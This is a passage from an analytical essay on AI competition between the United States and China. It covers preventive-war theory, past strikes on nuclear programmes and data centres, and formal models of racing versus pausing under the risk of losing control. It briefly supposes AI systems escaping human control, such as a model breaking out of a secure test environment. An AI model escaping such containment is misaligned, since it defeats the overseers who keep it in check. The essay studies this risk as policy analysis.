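When the rival's chance of winning rises only to 60%, a state has no reason to attack even if war would do no damage. Powell's argument therefore applies to shifts that are both large and rapid. When power shifts slowly, the rising state can compensate the declining one at each step. If AI progresses as gradually as Mazarr expects, the United States and China may never face the choice in the table's top row, but an intelligence explosion could present them with it.

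The example's most important assumption is that an attack ends the project. If an attack has only an even chance of ending it, the pressure to attack falls by as much as it would if the project had only an even chance of success. The example also assumes that both states know the odds, that the winner of a war takes everything, and that the rising state will later demand as much as its strength allows.

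It also treats the cost of war as known. An attack on a nuclear power might do the attacker little harm or might start a nuclear war. Suppose the attack itself has a cost of 1 and a nuclear war would add a further 50. With a pressure of 1.75, attacking makes sense only if the chance of nuclear war is below 1.5%. Few leaders could be that confident that bombing data centres in the United States or China wouldn't start a nuclear war. They might be more confident about a cyberattack that the victim could mistake for a fault.

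### Why a state would start a project that invites attack

*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains a difficulty that Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro found with the classic account. If everyone could see a dangerous project and knew that a rival would attack it, no state would start one. Preventive wars should therefore happen when the rival is unsure what the other state is doing. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the Iraq War of 2003, when the Bush administration wrongly believed that Saddam Hussein had a nuclear programme.

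This fits AI well, because it is hard to see what a rival's data centres are doing. One state may pursue a project in secret, hoping not to be caught, and another may attack to stop a project that does not exist. The blog thought the argument should ease fears of an American preventive war against China, because acquiring nuclear weapons is one of the easiest ways to shift power quickly and China did that long ago. But superintelligence might be another way to shift power quickly.

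Bas and Coe (2011) modelled how the spread of new military technologies can cause war. If one side already has the technology, war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. If neither side has it, as with superintelligence today, war is more likely when one side has a better chance of getting it, and when both fear that war will break out once either does. American companies lead in AI, so China has reason to think the United States has the better chance. Warnings that a war is coming could also make a state think it has less to lose by attacking early.

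Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled the race to AGI as a series of games and then added risks that build up for everyone, such as misuse, proliferation and AI that pursues the wrong goals. These shared risks could create conditions for cooperation, whereas in the example above, the fear that a rival will lose control makes an attack more attractive. Both results are plausible because a deal and an attack are alternative ways of stopping the rival, and a state that trusts the deal has no need to attack.

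### Why RAND researchers think war is unlikely

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways AGI might lead to a preventive war and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. RAND, where both work, later published a revised version with the same conclusion. Patell and Guest place their estimate near the bottom of the range of published opinion, and that of Hendrycks and his co-authors near the top. The estimates differ partly because they are predictions of different things. For example, Delaney's 60% chance that a frightened China would seriously sabotage American AI is consistent with a low chance of war.

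Burdette and Demelash base their analysis on four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes:

- the kind of shift in power that a state expects
- how well different preventive measures would work
- what those measures would cost
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable

The last of these covers both war and the fear that a stronger rival would make excessive demands. It helps correct the example, which assumes that the rising state always takes as much as it can. If the declining state saw only an even chance of this, it would be under much less pressure to attack. Patell and Guest hope that restraint by the United States would lower a rival's estimate of that chance.

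Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring "explosive growth and decisive military advantages", especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a state that is behind can expect to catch up and has less reason to risk an attack.

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. Telling leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, but not telling them seems crazy. Advisers probably couldn't keep it from them anyway, because AI companies describe their ambitions in public. Leaders who take superintelligence seriously enough to fear a rival's lead may also worry that nobody could control it.

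They might also learn that AGI would do less in battle than they feared. An AGI could make better and faster decisions than people, but Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that armies using it would face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victory over a great power extremely hard. If policymakers accept this, preventive war should be unlikely.

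Many leaders will be unsure. A RAND paper on preventive action, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, argues that uncertainty could make the pressure to attack especially strong, but could also discourage leaders from taking great risks when they can't tell how large or near the danger is. In the example, fear of an accident raises the pressure to attack, while doubt that the project would succeed lowers it.

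### Attacking to keep a monopoly

Burdette and Demelash also conclude that a leading state trying to preserve its monopoly on AGI is more likely to attack than a state trying to prevent a monopoly.

Suppose the United States has AGI and China does not, so that China would have only a 5% chance of winning a war now but a 50% chance once it catches up. The United States is the declining state because its lead is shrinking. The pressure to attack is 5 × 0.45 − 0.05, or 2.2, compared with 1.75 when a state tries to stop its rival from pulling ahead. The shift in power is the same size in both cases, but the pressure is higher here because a weak rival has less to offer today in exchange for peace. The leader might also use its AGI to reduce its own losses in the attack and make success more likely.

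However, the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. This is only one case, and the American arsenal was small then. A state with AGI might also find other ways to keep its lead, such as tightening chip controls or sabotaging its rival's research. And if Fearon is right that states would remain able to retaliate with nuclear weapons despite AI, war would still do enormous damage to the leading state.

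### What governments did about rivals' bombs

The United States came close to attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It knew by 1959 China was working on a bomb, and intelligence agencies expected a first test in 1963 or 1964. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), a 1960 estimate warned that China's "arrogant self-confidence" might lead it to miscalculate risks, and that a nuclear capability would make any miscalculation more dangerous. Many policymakers thought war with China was inevitable, which Burdette and Demelash would count as a reason to expect an attack.

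The National Security Archive (2001) reported from declassified documents that President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear facilities or sending in covert paramilitary forces, and that his aides discussed military action with senior Taiwanese officials. Early in 1964 President Johnson's aides took up the question. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons, and that the CIA planned covert action against the test site at Lop Nor. American officials also asked whether the Soviet Union would help, but it was not interested.

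The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. The Diplomat credits a State Department study with turning Washington away from war. Officials had other reasons for caution, but their view of what the bomb would do for China probably mattered a lot. According to the National Security Archive, a major State Department study of October 1963 concluded that the bomb's direct military value would be in deterring attacks on Chinese territory. A weapon that mainly protects its owner changes the balance of power much less than one that lets it conquer its neighbours.

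Israel did attack Iraq in June 1981, when its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israeli leaders believed the reactor would supply material for a bomb. It was a single large target above ground, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons and was already at war with Iran. An attack was therefore likely to work and unlikely to do Israel much harm, and it did not start a wider war. But Iraq then built up a secret uranium enrichment programme, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War.

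The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme was covert at first. Most experts attribute the Stuxnet computer worm, which slowed the programme without ending it, to the United States and Israel. *Superintelligence Strategy* cites Stuxnet as a precedent for covert sabotage of AI projects. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iranian nuclear and military sites, and American bombers then struck three nuclear sites. In the following months, international inspectors could not verify what had happened to Iran's highly enriched uranium. By March 2026 Iran was at war with the United States again.

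These cases support Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on the losses an attacker would expect. Israel and the United States attacked countries that had no nuclear weapons and little ability to strike back, while the United States did not attack China, a much larger country, even before it had nuclear weapons. No state has started a war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from developing a new weapon. The cases also suggest that an attack does not necessarily end a project. The attacks on Iraq and Iran delayed their projects and gave both governments a reason to hide what they built next.

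### How an AI project differs from a bomb project

Attacking an AI project in the United States or China would mean attacking a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop such a rival from "engaging in ostensibly harmless activity". Enriching uranium to weapons grade has few innocent explanations, but companies build data centres to run chatbots and process payments. A government that bombed one would have trouble explaining to its allies or its own public why this was self-defence.

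An attacking state would also have trouble choosing a target. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that nuclear weapons need enrichment plants and leave radiological traces, while AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, which dozens of facilities around the world can supply. A developer can also store copies of a trained model in several places, so destroying the building where it was trained would not destroy the model. The developer would, however, need other chips to run it.

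AGI might also arrive without any event as recognisable as a bomb test. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, warns that AGI's emergence might be neither sudden nor observable. The report also questions whether AGI would automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to find cost-effective uses for it.

Companies do most of the work in AI, whereas governments ran the bomb projects. This might make an attack harder to justify but would not necessarily prevent one. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers' reactions to AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. The writers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Beijing might therefore not believe Washington if it denied seeking dominance.

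Other differences make an attack easier. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that nobody can currently defend above-ground data centres against hypersonic missiles, whereas Iran put some of its centrifuges under a mountain. Even cheap weapons can do serious damage. On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. The attacks disrupted banking, payments and delivery apps across the region.

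Iran's Fars News Agency gave a different account of Bahrain, saying that Iran had deliberately targeted the facility to find out how such centres supported the enemy's "military and intelligence activities". Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) describes the attacks as probably the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict. It also notes that the US military runs some of its work on Amazon's cloud, including Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence tasks, though it is not publicly known whether the strikes affected this work. According to NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier*, American or Israeli forces reportedly hit a data centre in Tehran the same month. On 31 March, Iranian state media threatened a list of American companies that included Microsoft, Google and Nvidia.

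Iran was already at war when it hit these commercial data centres in neighbouring countries, so the strikes were not preventive attacks on an AI project. But they gave governments an example of data centres as military targets, and as armies rely more on AI, they will more often have a reason to attack data centres. If the United States and China went to war over something other than AI, each might well attack the other's data centres early.

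Some American analysts want the US government to consider attacking a rival's AI project before a war has begun. A CNAS report by Jacob Stokes recommends that the government rehearse the decision to intervene against a Chinese AGI project, including when and how to do so. Stokes thinks that in some circumstances the government should consider bombing the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, possibly before the system is finished. He recognises that this would cross a major threshold and could lead to general war. The report also recommends preparing to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first, which would be far less dangerous and might achieve much of the same purpose.

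### What advisers recommended in an exercise

RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, described in its *Infinite Potential* report, offers some evidence of how American officials might react. RAND ran the scenario six times. Participants advised the president in a discussion led by a person playing the national security adviser. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, they learned that a leading American AI company had asked for government support after passing a performance threshold that it said amounted to AGI.

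Participants had to judge whether either claim was true. Many of their recommendations would have sped up American AI. They often called for more investment and looser energy regulations, and looked for ways to give companies access to sensitive or even classified data. These measures cost less than an attack and carry less risk of immediate war, so a government would probably try them first.

Participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. But those who stressed the safety risks were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

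This supports Burdette and Demelash on the importance of beliefs, and it makes Clark's trap look less severe. Leaders can take AGI very seriously and conclude that they should negotiate. Still, the exercise is weak evidence about war, because the participants were giving advice in a simulation in which an American company might already have won. A Chinese government that was clearly losing would face a different choice. In the crisis exercises that Abecassis described, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects.

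### Taiwan as another route to war

China could hurt American AI without striking the United States. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those Nvidia designs. A blockade of Taiwan, or an attack on the factories there, could cut off the supply, though either could easily bring the United States into a war.

American export controls may make this option more attractive. If China can't buy the best Taiwanese chips, it loses less if their supply stops. A war would still hurt China badly, because its industries depend on many other Taiwanese chips and on foreign trade. Washington has also loosened its controls several times, giving China a little more to lose.

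Cutting off the chips would work slowly because data centres already running would continue to run, so China could not rely on a blockade to stop a project months from success. A blockade might do more in a long race, in which the United States had to keep buying huge numbers of new chips. Seizing the factories would be less useful than closing them, since they need foreign machines, materials and engineers that China would probably lose access to in a war.

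Taiwan's chip factories are also a source of future bargaining power, and *War as a Commitment Problem* lists disputes over such sources among the problems that can lead to war. Beijing already wants Taiwan for reasons unrelated to chips. If it believed that AI would soon let the United States defend the island easily, it might attack while it still had a good chance of winning.

A local conflict could then spread. Kempkey and colleagues estimate this kind of risk by multiplying the rate of smaller conflicts by the chances that great powers get involved, that the fighting escalates, and that efforts to calm it fail. None of the Cold War's smaller conflicts became a direct war between the great powers, but they attribute this to careful management, including direct communication and hours to decide. Over Taiwan, the United States would have a strong reason to get involved, and faster military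 systems could leave it less time to decide.

Building chip factories outside Taiwan would eventually make American AI less dependent on the island, and TSMC is already expanding in Arizona. But China could conclude that its chance to cut off the chip supply is shrinking each year. If it expects to need that option, it has a reason to use it before the new factories are ready.

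## How doubt about control changes the decision to race

A state that expects its rival to lose control of an AI system has more reason to attack the rival's project. It also has a reason to slow down its own project, because its system might escape control too. Whether it slows down depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be, how much it would lose by coming second, and what it expects the rival to do. Researchers have built several formal models of this choice, using illustrative numbers. These models cannot predict what a government will do, but they help to show which doubts would change its decision.

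### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and later models build on it. Each team has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of a disaster.

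A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. "Enmity" measures how much it minds losing, from 0, where it does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If every team knows how capable the others are, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival accepts a 70% risk of disaster, because if it were any more careful, the rival could overtake it by taking fewer precautions. With a lead of 0.9, it accepts a 10% risk. In this model, a comfortable lead makes the leader more careful, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope.

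The surprising result concerns information. Putting some example values into the paper's formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams, range of capability and enmity | No team knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, 0 to 1, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, 0 to 1, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
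| 5 teams, 0 to 2, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safest when no team knows where it stands, because a team then cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks if it is weak. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the danger comes from close races, in which a small cut in safety can decide the winner. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information, though the third row shows that openness can be safer than secrecy when the teams are less hostile.

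Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research in 2013 was close to the case in which nobody knows anything, because organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true in 2026, when companies can see their models improving from month to month.

### When openness helps and when it harms

In that first model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research also involves luck, so *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds a measure of how much a lead matters, called decisiveness. A state that is 0.2 ahead on the paper's scale has a 73% chance of winning when decisiveness is 5 and a 98% chance when it is 20. High decisiveness usually makes a race more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then greatly increases the chance of winning.

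Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. States compete less when they learn they are far apart in capability, but cut corners on safety to win when they learn they are close. In one example with very hostile states, openness is safer than secrecy until decisiveness reaches about 6, and more dangerous above that.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Honest disclosure might have prevented the rush. But disclosure sped up the race to launch a satellite. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, also in 1957, gave the United States public proof that it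 was behind in a close race, and President Eisenhower, who had not treated speed as a priority, made the American satellite programme urgent.

These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, and the missile case fits only in part. The United States kept building after it learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000 of its own. In the model, discovering such a large lead should have made it slow down.

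For AI, the effect of openness depends on how close the race is to its end. Emery-Xu and his co-authors expect decisiveness to be low in new fields and high once researchers are improving a technology they already understand. Early in the race for the atomic bomb, estimates of the uranium needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American and British governments were much surer of success. The United States later tested the bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

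If AI companies can now reach superintelligence mostly by extending methods that already work, the race is closer to its 1942 stage, and Kreps's proposal to let rivals see each other's test results could make both sides hurry. Her proposal is safer if superintelligence needs an idea nobody has had yet.

Governments might try to avoid the problem by sharing evidence of danger without revealing how capable their systems are. This is difficult because the same test often reveals both. For example, if Washington shared evidence that an American model had broken out of a secure test environment, Beijing would learn that American models are hard to control and also that they are very good at hacking.

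### When a shared danger is enough to stop a race

RAND's Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced the choice to two options. Each of two countries can develop AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate by spending less effort on reducing risks. One of them will certainly get there first, and if both choose the same pace, each has an even chance. The model needs four more quantities:

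- *A* is the value of AGI to the country that develops it first.
- *B* is its value to the other country.
- *x* is the chance that a country at the baseline pace gets there first if its rival accelerates. It is less than 0.5.
- *c* is the cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and conflict between great powers.

A country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. When the gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. When *c* is larger, they are in a coordination game, much like Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

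Suppose *x* is 0.3, *A* is 100 and *B* is 20. The gain is then 0.2 × 80, or 16, and a country can expect these payoffs:

| | Rival stays at the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at the baseline | 60 | 44 − *c* |
| Accelerate | 76 − *c* | 60 − *c* |

If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates against a slower rival gets 66 instead of 60, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 each. If *c* is 30, a country that accelerates against a slower rival gets only 46, so both can safely stay at the baseline as long as each trusts the other to do so.

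The right-hand column shows that when the rival accelerates, accelerating too is better by 16 however large *c* is, because both countries bear *c* either way. A country should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 16/*c*. This threshold is 80% when *c* is 20, about 53% when it is 30, and 16% when it is 100. Greater fear of disaster therefore reduces the trust countries need to cooperate, but they always need some.

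In a second version, AGI might arrive in any of many rounds, and the countries earn money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose *c* is 10 again, so that accelerating against a slower rival is worth an extra 6 when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will still prefer the slower pace if it earns about 0.7 more per round that way. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn 6 more per round, so restraint becomes harder as AGI seems closer. Going slower is also unlikely to earn more, because AI companies attract customers by releasing better models sooner.

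### When it pays to pause alone

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, that fear of losing control could lead even a selfish state to pause. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the Statement on Superintelligence. Their model has two states, which may or may not be equally capable, and each chooses to race or pause. The choice depends on four quantities:

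- *C* is how bad losing control would be, measured against the value of winning safely, which counts as 1. If *C* is 5, a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good.
- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, so at *W* = 1 it gets nothing.
- *s* is the level of safety. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, which means that a racing state has a 15% chance of causing a disaster if it wins.
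- *σ* (sigma) is uncertainty. The larger it is, the less a lead or a burst of speed affects who wins.

The 15% is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on this scale.

In the model of Armstrong and his co-authors, a disaster is the worst outcome for a team, and at full enmity losing is equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar assumption in its race model but calls it unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs. Letting *C* rise above zero corrects this assumption but does not always favour caution. If defeat is less bad than assumed, a state that races and loses is less badly off, so a government that thinks disaster unlikely may find racing more tempting.

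Suppose two states are equally capable, *W* is 1 and *σ* is 0.1. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of a safe win, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to 82%, and its expected payoff is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above about 1.6, so a mutual pause is then stable.

If its rival races, a state that pauses has only an 18% chance of winning and still faces the danger from the rival's AI. Pausing is therefore its best choice only when *C* is above about 8.9.

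These two thresholds produce three of the model's four outcomes. Below 1.6 both states race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in a Trust game, where each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 both pause without needing to trust each other, an outcome called Safe Harmony. The fourth, Subversion, requires one state to be well ahead. The frontrunner is then confident enough to pause, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races.

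The thresholds depend heavily on uncertainty and on who is ahead:

| | Equal states, *σ* = 0.1 | Equal states, *σ* = 0.2 | Frontrunner, *σ* = 0.1, lead of 0.2 | Laggard in the same race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses, when *C* is above | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Pauses whatever the rival does, when *C* is above | 8.9 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

The last two columns describe a frontrunner with an 88% chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It needs little fear to pause, so this model also suggests that a large lead encourages caution. But when *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the laggard uses the frontrunner's pause to race. (*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology, is less worried about laggards. Unless the competitors are very hostile, a laggard there waits until it has caught up before using the technology.)

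A smaller prize also makes a pause easier to sustain. If *W* falls to 0.7, the thresholds for equal states with *σ* at 0.1 fall to 0.8 and 5.9. If Fearon is right that superintelligence would not overcome nuclear deterrence, *W* is lower than people who want to race believe.

Fear can justify pausing alone in Roussel's model but not in RAND's, because Abraham and her colleagues assume that a single country's acceleration brings the full harm, whoever wins. In Roussel's model, the danger depends on the winner's precautions, so a careful state prevents the disaster if it wins. Roussel's assumption fits a single, final project better, while RAND's fits a race in which every dangerous experiment along the way could go wrong. Emery-Xu and his co-authors examined cases between these two assumptions and found that the more the loser's precautions matter, the less both states invest in safety.

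### Can it be built, can anyone control it, and what does the rival think?

Roussel and his co-authors describe *σ* as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Their equations don't quite match this description, because one side always wins in them. In practice *σ* measures how much luck affects the outcome. It is the inverse of Emery-Xu's decisiveness, so a *σ* of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10, and 0.2 to 5.

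Doubt about whether anyone can build the technology has much less effect. If AGI has only a 50% chance of being possible in the RAND example, the expected gain from accelerating falls from 16 to 8. But if *c* is 10, the expected cost also falls, to 5, so accelerating is still worthwhile. A sceptical government has no more reason to hold back than a convinced one, unless racing has costs that apply even if AGI never arrives.

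Racing has such costs because data centres are expensive and a race may provoke sabotage. If they came to 4 in this example, a government that was sure AGI was possible would still accelerate against a slower rival, for a net gain of 2. A government that thought the chance was even would expect to lose 1 and would hold back. Doubt about feasibility therefore matters mostly because of these costs, and it will matter less if companies are already paying for the data centres to run ordinary AI.

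Doubt about control directly affects the decision to race. It covers both how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, and a leader might accept one but not the other. Suppose racing brings the same gain in speed as in Roussel's first example, but a government thinks the risk of disaster is 5% instead of 15%. Its threshold for joining a mutual pause rises from 1.6 to 6.8, and at a risk of 1% the threshold is about 38. Persuading this government that a disaster would be terrible achieves little until it also accepts that one could happen.

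A government should take the risk into account even when it is unsure how large it is. In this model, a government that thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 29% should act exactly as if it were sure of the average, 15%. In politics, uncertainty often makes governments less cautious, because officials may treat a danger that nobody can measure as if it were zero.

A government also has to guess what its rival believes. *Against racing to AGI* argues that whether states slow down may depend mostly on whether each thinks its adversaries see advanced AI as extremely dangerous or as a route to dominance. In the RAND example, suppose *c* is 30 for both countries, so each will pause only if it is at least about 53% confident that the other will. Both fear a disaster, but China thinks there is only a 40% chance that the United States does, and expects an unworried America to race. China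 therefore races. If the United States knows what China thinks, it races too. Both would have paused if their shared fear had been common knowledge, meaning that each knew of it and knew that the other did too.

Mistakes about how the rival sees the race itself can have the same effect. As Emery-Xu and his co-authors point out, a government that thinks luck will decide the race might still cut corners if it believes its rival thinks every small lead counts.

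Patell and Guest model a related doubt, about whether the winning state would abuse its power. They reverse a standard model of deterrence, so that a state tries to show restraint instead of resolve. A government that fears losing control of its AI can show that fear more easily than a state can show restraint in using power, because slowing its own project is a visible sacrifice. But a rival might suspect that technical trouble had slowed the project.

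### When only one side is afraid

All these models, except an extension by Emery-Xu and his co-authors, assume that the two sides fear disaster equally. Roussel's thresholds can still be applied to each state separately. Suppose two equally capable states have *σ* at 0.1, one with a *C* of 5 and the other with a *C* of 1. The second state's *C* is below 1.6, so it races whatever happens. The first would join a mutual pause, but its *C* is below 8.9, so it will not pause alone. Both states therefore race, as they would if neither feared disaster.

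If the worried state has a *C* of 10, it pauses alone. Its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%, but the risk of disaster falls only from 15% to 12%, because its reckless rival will probably win. When luck matters more, with *σ* at 0.2, the worried state keeps a 32% chance of winning if it pauses alone, and the risk of disaster falls to 10%, so even a *C* of 5 is enough to make it pause.

Emery-Xu and his co-authors find the same pressure when states differ in how much they care about avoiding a disaster. They assume that democracies care more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy chooses less safety when it faces an autocracy than when it faces another democracy.

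Persuading the less worried government therefore matters most. In the example, raising the worried state's *C* from 5 to 8 changes nothing, but raising the other's from 1 to 2 makes a mutual pause possible. The pause still isn't certain, because a state with a *C* of 2 should pause only if it is at least 79% confident that its rival will. A state with a *C* of 5 needs to be only 20% confident.

These models leave out the option of sabotage, which a frightened state could try against an unworried rival's project because pausing its own would do little to protect it.

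### What Trump and Xi have said

On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump said that unnamed "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that he accepted a need for some regulation but gave no details. He also thought that winning the race would help to deal with the risks. That week he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the country already had one, according to *The vast majority of Americans are hostile to AI* (The Irish Times, 2026).

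In the models' terms, Trump has described a very large winner's advantage and a very small risk of disaster, the combination that most favours racing. His remark about winning may also mean that he thinks an American superintelligence would be safer than a Chinese one, a belief the models do not include. If so, he may see racing as a way to reduce the danger. Amodei also worries that Chinese projects would take more risks, but he concludes that the United States should use its lead to slow down.

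The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that at the White House on 24 September, Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", while Trump had just posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". According to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026), Xi repeated the point in their talks and proposed working together against misuse.

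This is weak evidence that Xi fears losing control of AI. He gave up nothing by saying it, and "human control" could mean either a soldier approving a strike or a company shutting down a system. China also has more to gain from a slowdown while it is behind. In November 2026, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a far more specific essay, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Officials who read the journal now know that they can discuss this danger openly, but the essay does not show that Beijing would give up any AI progress to avoid it.

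If both leaders mean what they say, the state that is ahead is the less worried one. This reverses the assumption that Emery-Xu and his co-authors made about democracies and autocracies. It also makes a pause less likely. In the table above, a laggard would pause alone only if its *C* were above 16.4, so China would have to be extremely afraid to stop development while the United States raced. The United States, as the frontrunner, could pause most easily, but its president says the danger is not real.

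Other Americans are much more worried. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that a leading safety researcher at Anthropic put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at 10%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also slowed his company's development in September, saying that American competitive pressure could not justify recklessness. Even leaders who believed such estimates might still race. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

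Roussel and his co-authors think governments are becoming more concerned. They cite the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that followed. Most of this happened before Trump returned to office, and a government can set up a safety institute without intending to slow down. These steps suggest that officials consider the risk worth studying, but they are weaker evidence that officials' *C* is near the level needed for a pause.

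Expressions of concern can also mislead a rival. Asia Times reported that in the summer of 2026, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race. A reader in Beijing who believed them would conclude that America was worried about China, and would not learn whether it was worried about AI itself.

### Limits of the models

Nobody can measure *C* or *W* for a real government. This is a serious problem because Roussel's model predicts a race when *C* is 1 and a possible pause when it is 2, and an analyst could not tell from any speech or policy document which value applies. The models are more reliable for predicting whether a change makes racing more or less likely than for predicting whether it is large enough to change a government's decision.

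The pause in Roussel's model is also milder than the halt that the Statement on Superintelligence calls for, because when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. The model assumes that a pause removes the risk completely, but nobody knows how to achieve this. If careful development still carried a 5% risk, pausing would be less attractive relative to racing. A state in the model also can't choose an intermediate option, such as slowing down only as much as its lead allows, as Amodei proposes.

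Several other simplifications affect the results:

- Most of the models have two players. In Armstrong's model, going from two teams to five generally increases the danger, and the real race includes several American companies as well as Chinese ones.
- They treat each country as a single decision-maker. An American president faces elections every four years and may value a quick success more than the country as a whole should.
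- They assume that coming first is better. A state that could copy the winner's system cheaply might prefer to let its rival take the risks.
- They assume that cutting corners makes a project faster. Abraham and her colleagues note that a series of small accidents could cause a public backlash and slow it down.
- In Roussel's model, the race ends when one state wins. The loser might carry on and build an unsafe system of its own.

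The main models also leave out learning. A state that pauses for a year might discover that its systems are easier to control than it feared, or much harder, and could then reconsider whether to race. This makes a short pause more valuable than it is in the models, especially for a government that is unsure of the risk. The possibility that the state will resume racing also gives a rival reason to doubt that the pause will last.

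## Does a human in military decisions prevent unwanted escalation?

The United States and China are already putting AI into their armed forces. In a crisis, it could contribute to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows more violent although no leader intended it to. Models of a race to superintelligence leave out this danger, which could arrive well before anyone wins the race. The usual proposal is to keep a person in the decision. This probably helps, but how much depends on details that governments have mostly left out of their promises, such as how long the person has to decide and whether they can check the AI's output.

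### What governments have promised

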